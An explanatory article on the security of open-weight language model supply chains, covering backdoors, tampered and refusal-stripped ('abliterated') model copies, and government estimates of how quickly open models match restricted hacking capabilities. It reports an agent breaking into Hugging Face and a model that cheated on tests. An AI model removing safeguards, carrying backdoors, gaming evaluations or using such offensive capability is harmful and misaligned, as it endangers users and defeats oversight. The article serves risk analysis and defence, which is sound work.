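# Security of cheap, widely available language models and their supply chains

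## What the supply chain of a language model is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Companies use these models to answer customers, search documents and write software. Few companies train their own; the rest pay a developer for access to a model or use one that somebody else has published. A published model has often been handled by several people or organisations since it was first trained. The supply chain of a language model consists of the people and organisations that gather the data, train the model, publish it, alter it, run it and build it into a product, together with the files and services that pass between them.

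The chain matters for security because capable models are now cheap and plentiful. Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, holds more than three million of them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's autumn report. Companies need to know the origin of any model they adopt, and governments and developers that decide who may have a model need to know where copies go.

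### The basic terms

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A modern model has billions of them. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors and executives, argues that weights are less dangerous than ordinary software because a file of plain numbers cannot run anything by itself. But it also argues that nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, because no single line holds a given behaviour, and the numbers behind a hidden behaviour look like all the others in the file.

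The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service it controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, security researcher Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control all your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home. Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, so people who download the model can't repeat or check the training.

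Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Developers safeguard their models against misuse by training them to refuse certain requests or by using filters, monitoring and account bans. Of these safeguards, a downloaded model includes only the trained refusals.

There are several ways to make a new model from an existing one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. Silicon Sands News gives the example of a 10-megabyte adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without access to its weights. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight at lower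 numerical precision. For example, 27 billion weights need 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on one good consumer graphics card.

A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where people upload and download models and datasets. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

### From training data to a finished product

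Researchers described models as having a supply chain before today's language models existed. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "machine learning model supply chain". They trained a network to read American street signs correctly, except that it mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, so a later user could inherit it without knowing. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported more than 100 models on Hugging Face whose files could run an attacker's code on loading, according to Silicon Sands News. The supply chain grew quickly after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and other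 Chinese companies followed. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, according to the spring report by Hugging Face (2026). In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes uploaded datasets, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

How finely to divide the supply chain depends on the purpose. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 stages in four layers (data, model, distribution and application), with a boundary wherever there is a change in who has access, which files are exposed or how access is gained. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages and gives more space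 to the tools and memory around a running model. Both maps are based on reviews of the literature, so they show where an attack could enter but not how often one does. The map below follows the points at which a model, or a request to it, passes from one party to another.

| Stage | Who acts | What they hand on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Web scrapers, dataset publishers, paid annotators | A collection of text and code |
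| Pre-training | A developer with a large computing cluster | A base model that can continue any text |
| Later training | The developer, with people who write and rate answers | A finished model that follows instructions and refuses some requests |
| Publication | The developer, usually through a hub | A package: weights, configuration, a tokenizer (the file that governs how text splits into fragments), a licence, sometimes scripts |
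| Modification | Other companies, hobbyists, community accounts | A fine-tuned or quantised copy, or an adapter |
| Hosting | A cloud company, or the adopter on its own machines | Answers from a running model |
| Gateway | A reseller that relays requests to many hosts | One account and one bill for many models |
| Application | The adopting company | A product with data and tools attached |

Programmers at an imaginary insurance company want an assistant that writes code. The supply chain for that assistant starts with a large developer that collects public text and program code. Anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can add to that collection, so Batzolis and colleagues list outsiders acting through scraped data as one class of attacker. The developer then pre-trains the model, adjusting its weights until it predicts this material well. In later training, the developer has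 the model imitate sample answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters prefer. Batzolis and colleagues treat these as separate stages because the people who prepare the sample answers could corrupt the first, while those who rank the answers could corrupt the second.

The developer publishes the resulting 27-billion-parameter model on a hub under a permissive licence. A small software firm fine-tunes it on more code and uploads its version. A volunteer with no tie to either quantises the firm's version to 4 bits and uploads the quantised copy.

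Third parties make nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. GGUF is a file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary hardware. By August, the Hugging Face hub held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to this format, and Alibaba's own team had made 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 compressed copies of a single Qwen model from seven uploaders, none of them Alibaba. Copies can differ, so the benchmark measures how far each one's predictions drift from those of the uncompressed model. Unsloth, a community account that publishes such builds, is the third-largest source of derivative models on the site, according to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Independent developers' share of all downloads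 rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and Hugging Face says these intermediaries now steer much of what a typical user can run.

A hosting company loads the volunteer's copy, since a smaller file costs less to serve, and sells access by the token, a fragment of text that models read and write. The insurer reaches this host only through its account with a gateway, which offers a menu of models and may send the same request to different hosts on different days. The insurer's staff see only the model's name on the menu, so they cannot tell that the host is running a compressed copy or who made it.

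Finally, the insurer's engineers turn the assistant into an agent by connecting it to their code repository, a terminal where it can run tests, and their bug tracker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that text harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. A fault from any earlier stage, which would otherwise have produced a bad paragraph, can now change the insurer's working software.

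The insurer's paperwork will also mostly cover the later stages of the chain. Batzolis and colleagues compared the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, the EU AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and found that duties to document, log and report are concentrated at distribution and application. Developers make the choices that determine how a model behaves, such as which data to use and what to train it to refuse, at earlier stages, where regulators see least.

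### What "commoditised" means

A product is a commodity when buyers care little who made it, so sellers compete on price. Calling language models a commodity means both that several developers offer models of similar quality and that several hosts sell the same model.

There is good evidence that the models are similar in quality. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from its rival Moonshot AI, each solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test that runs every model in the same agent framework. It also reports that the leading open models are about two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. Buyers appear to treat such models as interchangeable. According to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a large gateway, all came from Chinese developers in July 2026, including Tencent, Xiaomi,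 DeepSeek and MiniMax. 龙 also describes companies sending simple tasks to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for hard reasoning.

There is less evidence that competition between hosts lowers prices. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that competing hosts push prices toward the cost of computing. This is plausible, because any company with servers can run public weights, but the proposal gives no prices as evidence. Kimi K3 is a counterexample, at least in its first days. When the weights came out on 27 July 2026, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

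Kimi K3 also differs from a commodity in how much hardware it needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, so the published version is already compressed. Some developers report running it on clusters of consumer graphics cards, but mostly only organisations with substantial hardware can run it. Anyone can download the files, but in practice everyone else needs a host to run the model for them.

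The licence then limits who may be that host. The terms that accompany Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* let anyone use, modify, republish and sell the model free of charge, with these conditions:

- A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of the model or of anything derived from it.
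- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".
- Purely internal use is exempt from both rules, and so is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

A gateway that only relays requests to other companies' hosts does not count as selling the model as a service. Companies that run the model themselves mostly do, and the commentary site Interconnected judges that almost every cloud platform reselling models is already over the threshold. Moonshot can therefore bargain with most of K3's potential hosts, which may be why so few undercut its price, though nobody has published the agreements. Such terms are unusual for a Chinese release. The Manhattan Institute found that, among models above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared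 with 29% of American ones. The word "commoditised" therefore describes the insurer's mid-sized, freely licensed model well, but it only partly describes the largest open-weight models.

Download figures show whose models people build on. China comes first in three different counts, but the shares depend heavily on what is counted. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face and American models 36.5%. A Stanford analysis of the year to August 2025, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, gives 17.1% and 15.8%. Another study, described in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, covered only popular new models and found 44.2% and 27.9%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the counts treat models with no clear nationality, which are made by individuals and loose groups.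 These models account for about half of all downloads over the site's history, and including them in the total lowers every country's share.

Figures for single companies need the same care. Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 2,045 million for 2026 up to August. That count excludes downloads from Alibaba's own hub. Both numbers are far higher than the 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta that *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) takes from the same Hugging Face report. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A download by an automated nightly test counts as much as one by a bank that depends on the model, and requests sent to a hosted model are not counted. According to The AI Wire, models under 1 billion parameters account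 for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, so these statistics reveal little about who uses the most capable open models.

### Access and trust

The chain raises two security questions, one about access and one about trust. The access question is who gains the model's capabilities. It matters to developers deciding whether to publish a model and governments deciding whether to forbid publication, because a published model reaches both criminals and security teams, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. The trust question is whether users get the model they intended to get. The insurer chose a fine-tuned coding model from a menu, but its programmers use whatever file the host loaded, which may be a carelessly compressed copy, a different version or a copy with a backdoor.

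Both questions arise because anyone who can download a model can also alter it and publish the result. The K3 licence, like permissive licences, grants the rights to modify and redistribute the model. This freedom lets a hospital adapt a model to its own records and a volunteer shrink one to fit a laptop. It also lets anyone remove a model's refusals and share the result. CBS News found that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for such models, returns more than 8,000 results. The same freedom lets an attacker upload a tampered copy under a familiar-looking name.

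The problems of access and trust nevertheless need different remedies. A cryptographic signature can prove that a file is exactly what its publisher released, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using the file. Keeping weights closed denies outsiders the file and shortens the chain, but the customer must still trust the developer's training data and any gateway between them. Sometimes a problem of access becomes a problem of trust further down the chain. For example, somebody might strip the refusals from a model for private use and upload the result. If a second person then fine-tunes that copy for programming and a third compresses it, the insurer could end up running a model without safeguards, even though nobody later in the chain meant to remove them. The insurer would have little recourse against the original developer. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is", without warranty of any kind, which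 is typical of open licences.

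## Estimating when a restricted capability becomes widely available

Keeping a model closed delays the spread of its capabilities until somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things. A restriction is more useful when that delay is longer. The delay is also the time that maintainers of browsers, operating systems and company networks have to repair flaws before attackers can run a comparable model without supervision. Forecasters usually estimate when a capability will become widely available by measuring how long earlier capabilities took to spread, then adding that time to the release date of the newest closed model.

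### The procedure

An estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose a test of the capability that causes concern.
2. Find the first closed model that passed the test and note when it came out.
3. Find the first open-weight model with a matching result and note when its weights became public. The time between the two dates is the capability lag.
4. Work out what a successful run of the open-weight model costs.
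5. Work out what hardware the model needs, because that determines who can run it in private.

Estimates of when a restricted capability becomes widely available depend heavily on the test used. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model it announced in April 2026. The model could find complex vulnerabilities, but Anthropic worried most about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. A test of bug-finding alone would therefore not show when the ability that most worried Anthropic became widely available. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, was already in roughly the same range as Mythos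 at targeted vulnerability detection. That would make the lag two months, but GLM-5.2 was still far from the frontier at building exploits.

Estimates also need to distinguish a model's launch from the publication of its weights, because an attacker who wants to remove the model's safeguards needs the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

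### The access effect and the performance effect

Capabilities spread partly because they become cheaper to reproduce. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two trends that lower this cost. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better training methods need less computation to reach a given level of performance. More actors can therefore afford to train a model to that level, which they call the access effect. An actor who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

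Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls to a third each year (an invented rate). A group with a ninth of the leading developer's budget could then match today's best model in two years. In general, a group with 1/*k* of the leader's budget follows after log *k* / log *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which costs fall each year. But after the two years in this example, the leader's unchanged budget also buys nine times as much effective training. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and usually have more capable models by the time others catch up.

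This calculation assumes that each group trains its own model. But once one capable developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. The date of wide availability therefore depends on when such a developer decides to publish, and it can come well before an average group could afford the training. Distillation from closed models may bring the date forward further.

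### The UK measurement of the lag

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its first public analysis of the lag between closed and open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, came out in July 2026. AISI picked two models that were contenders for the best open-weight model when they were released, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models whose results were most similar.

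AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. It sorts the tasks by the kind of person who could normally do them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

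AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities for an attacker to find. The one it describes most fully, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

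AISI concludes that the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The 4 months comes from the narrow tasks and the 7 from the ranges, so the new figure isn't a margin of error around a single lag. It also describes only the best open-weight model. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best hacking model of its time. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is fairly thin, since it comes from comparing two recent models with internal tests from 2025.

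AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has many of them and only a few ranges. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, gives more weight to the ranges. He suspects that open-weight models can look strong yet generalise less well than closed ones. The stall at step 11 is consistent with that suspicion, but a model that lacked one particular skill could also stall there.

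The study also compared costs, using the prices that the developers advertise:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price as a multiple of open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
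| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |

The narrow-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they measure the cost of easy work. For hard tasks, the relevant figure is the average cost per success. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average and pays *c*/*p*. A model with cheaper runs can therefore cost more per success. A $46 run that works one time in ten costs $460 per success, while an $85 run that works six times in ten costs about $142.

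### Kimi K3 as a test case

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together a few days before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, and the most capable of them succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

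The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and models earn credit for each stage they complete on the way to a working exploit. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

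K3's single complete run shows that the model can attack a small, badly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a way in. It shows much less about attacks on a defended company, because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. The average of 17 steps represents less than half of the work because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

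The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what K3 and a closed model will do for an ordinary customer is therefore probably smaller than the gap in ability.

None of these results gives a lag in months, because the two institutes don't say when a closed model first averaged 17 steps.

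### General lags and falling prices

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures the lag across many subjects. In 2024 it found that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines the results of many tests. An average like this rests on far more data than AISI's figure, but it is not specific to hacking.

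But the lag differs between fields, and not always in the same direction. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On a mathematics test, SMT 2025, the model scored 93.1%, slightly above the 91.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was three months older. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%, and it also fell short of Anthropic's Opus 4, which was older still. A forecast based on the lag in mathematics would have predicted open-weight models with GPT-5's hacking ability too early. Seven months later, a different model lagged less in hacking than in overall ability. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 in hacking.

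Costs also fall over time, but researchers disagree about how fast. In 2025 Epoch found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, measured the price of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use when they reason at length. It found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

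Toby Ord of Oxford University argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost of running the newest agents on the longest tasks they can do may be rising. This is compatible with falling prices, because an old capability can get cheaper while the newest one gets more expensive, as one would expect from the access and performance effects.

A $46 run of GLM-5.2 would cost between $4.60 and $9.20 after a year at the MIT rates, and about five cents at Epoch's fastest rate. None of these rates comes from hacking tests. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars will care far more about how often a run works than about whether it costs nine dollars or five cents.

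### Dating a match for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to that date gives a window for wide availability from early August to early November 2026. Using Epoch's general lag of 3 months instead gives early July.

AISI warned that the lag it measured between closed and open-weight models does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It measured that lag using closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and open-weight models had not yet had to match a jump of that size.

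A more general reason for the warning is that AISI measures how old the equally good closed model is when a new open-weight model appears, while a forecaster needs to know how long a new closed model will go unmatched. These two lags are equal only if the lag holds steady. If open-weight developers stall just below a jump in capability, AISI's lag grows by a month every month until one of them gets past it. The wait for an open-weight match to Mythos Preview would equal AISI's lag on the day the match appeared, which nobody could know in July.

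By December 2026 there were three main candidates:

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Time after Mythos Preview | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-June 2026 | Over 2 months | Similar at finding vulnerabilities, well behind the frontier at exploiting them |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Nearly 4 months | Better than GLM-5.2, but no arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Nearly 5 months | Close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench |

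Only GLM-5.3 has a good claim to match Mythos Preview. When Anthropic ran both models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models Anthropic expected in April "have now arrived".

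They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but people without that commercial interest mostly agree. CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends open models and considers many of the warnings about them exaggerated, but accepts that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

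"By all measures" is an overstatement. According to KrASIA, Z.ai itself says GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying vulnerabilities than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular first saw progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Measured from that model, the lag could be as long as eight months.

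Memorisation may also have inflated some of the scores. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found. Irregular has seen the same thing in closed models, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour either open or closed models. The vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are also public, so memorisation could affect those scores too. Better evidence comes from sessions in which Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown vulnerabilities, which it couldn't have memorised. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer.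 However, the model had experts working with it in these sessions.

Scores from different laboratories can't be compared directly either. Mythos Preview built complete exploits in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, while the best closed models in the UK-US test reached arbitrary code execution on almost half of the vulnerabilities. The UK-US group may have included newer models, and the two set-ups probably differed. A match between two models is only convincing when one evaluator tests both in the same way, as Anthropic did here.

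On this evidence, the first match at building exploits came in late August, inside AISI's window and near its early end. Epoch's figure of three months would have been too short. But one correct forecast with a window three months wide is weak support for the method, and how the match happened was hard to foresee. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet Z.ai reports that its overall ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The improvement came from later training and took about two months, so a forecaster who watched only for new and larger base models would have missed it.

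The best closed models had also improved. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This is an example of the performance effect, because outsiders had caught up with the April model but selected defenders now had a better one.

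### Elicitation, true costs and hardware

A low score can mean that a model is weak or that the tester used it badly. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by giving it suitable instructions, tools and enough tokens. *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, by Iozzo, compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. The open-weight models did worse on harder programs, but a good harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds back the results) closed most of the gap. AISI did not specially tune its set-up for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly. Weak elicitation makes a match seem to arrive later than it did. Attackers can also keep improving their harnesses for years after the weights are released, so retesting an old model can move the date of a match earlier.

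List prices are a poor guide to what an attacker pays. A seller may charge less than its costs to win customers, or add a large margin. AISI used the developers' advertised prices for its comparison but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, and it notes that real costs may vary. A list price also applies only if a host accepts the work. An attacker who wants to hide the work from hosts has to rent or buy machines, and pays for them even when they are idle.

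Token prices also leave out the expertise of the people using the model. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability and another known one. The model combined the two into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40. The researchers spent only 20 minutes on it, but they knew which vulnerabilities to choose and could recognise a working exploit, so a novice might not get the same result for the same price.

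A downloadable model can be far too large to run on a laptop, and overlooking this is the most common source of confusion. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes. Storing them takes 18 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 44 consumer cards with 32 gigabytes each, plus the memory the model needs while running. GLM-5.3 is smaller. It shares its base model with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, so its weights need about 372 gigabytes at 4 bits and could fit on five of the data-centre cards. A criminal group could rent those, but very few individuals own them.

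"Widely available" can therefore mean several things. Once a host loads the weights, anyone with an account can use the model, though the host can watch for misuse and close the account. Organisations with their own servers can use it unobserved from the day the weights come out. Individuals who want to run it on their own computers have to wait for a much smaller model to reach the same level. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For Mythos Preview that would mean October 2026 to April 2027, but this is again a general lag, so applying it to hacking has the same problems.

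Finally, the published weights may differ from the model that the evaluators tested. A developer can reduce a model's hacking ability before release, for instance by leaving relevant material out of its training. A forecast based on the developer's hosted version would then be too early. The UK-US assessment of K3 took place before the weights came out, and Z.ai's two-week delay also left time for changes. Irregular avoided the problem by testing the official download of GLM-5.3. Even then, a low score applies only to the unmodified weights, because others can fine-tune the model and may restore some of the lost ability.

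## Judging what widely available models add for attackers and defenders

The harm from publishing a model depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. An open-weight model that matches a restricted one gives criminals a new tool, but they broke into networks before they had language models, and some can buy or steal access to closed ones. Defenders get the same tool, so a full judgement also has to count what they gain.

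### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. They adapted them from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. One of their worked examples is the automated search for software vulnerabilities:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
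2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models. Attackers already had tools that search for vulnerabilities automatically, and they need only one that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not open everything, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open-weight models for this search.
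5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. They can use the same models to test their own software, and they can see activity on their own systems that attackers cannot.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that better models will not sharply change the balance.

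They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, many of the models ran on a phone, and defences were weak. A single verdict on all open models would have been wrong about one of the two cases.

Step 4 also depends on the baseline. Anyone deciding whether to restrict weights needs a comparison with closed models, because a comparison with a world without AI measures what AI adds rather than what publishing the weights adds. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get around their safeguards too. The method covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, and it does not weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the harm.

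### Attacks with cheap models in 2026

In 2024, step 4 of the vulnerability example was empty. There is now good evidence that attackers use cheap models, but much less evidence that using these models helps them break into more places.

The boldest claim comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports its finding that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malicious software. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* notes that TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, though it considers DeepSeek popular with Chinese hackers because it performs well and they can customise it. Because the figure compares attacks before and after the groups adopted AI, new orders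 from above, more staff or better detection by TeamT5 could explain part of the increase. State groups also already have money and skilled people, so the figure is a poor guide to how much a cheap model helps a beginner.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a far narrower but much more detailed view. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent framework called Hermes Agent and was instructing it through Telegram. The agent accidentally put the hacker's whole home directory online, including target lists, settings and session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the hacker was giving the models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers believe the hacker worked independently of any state.

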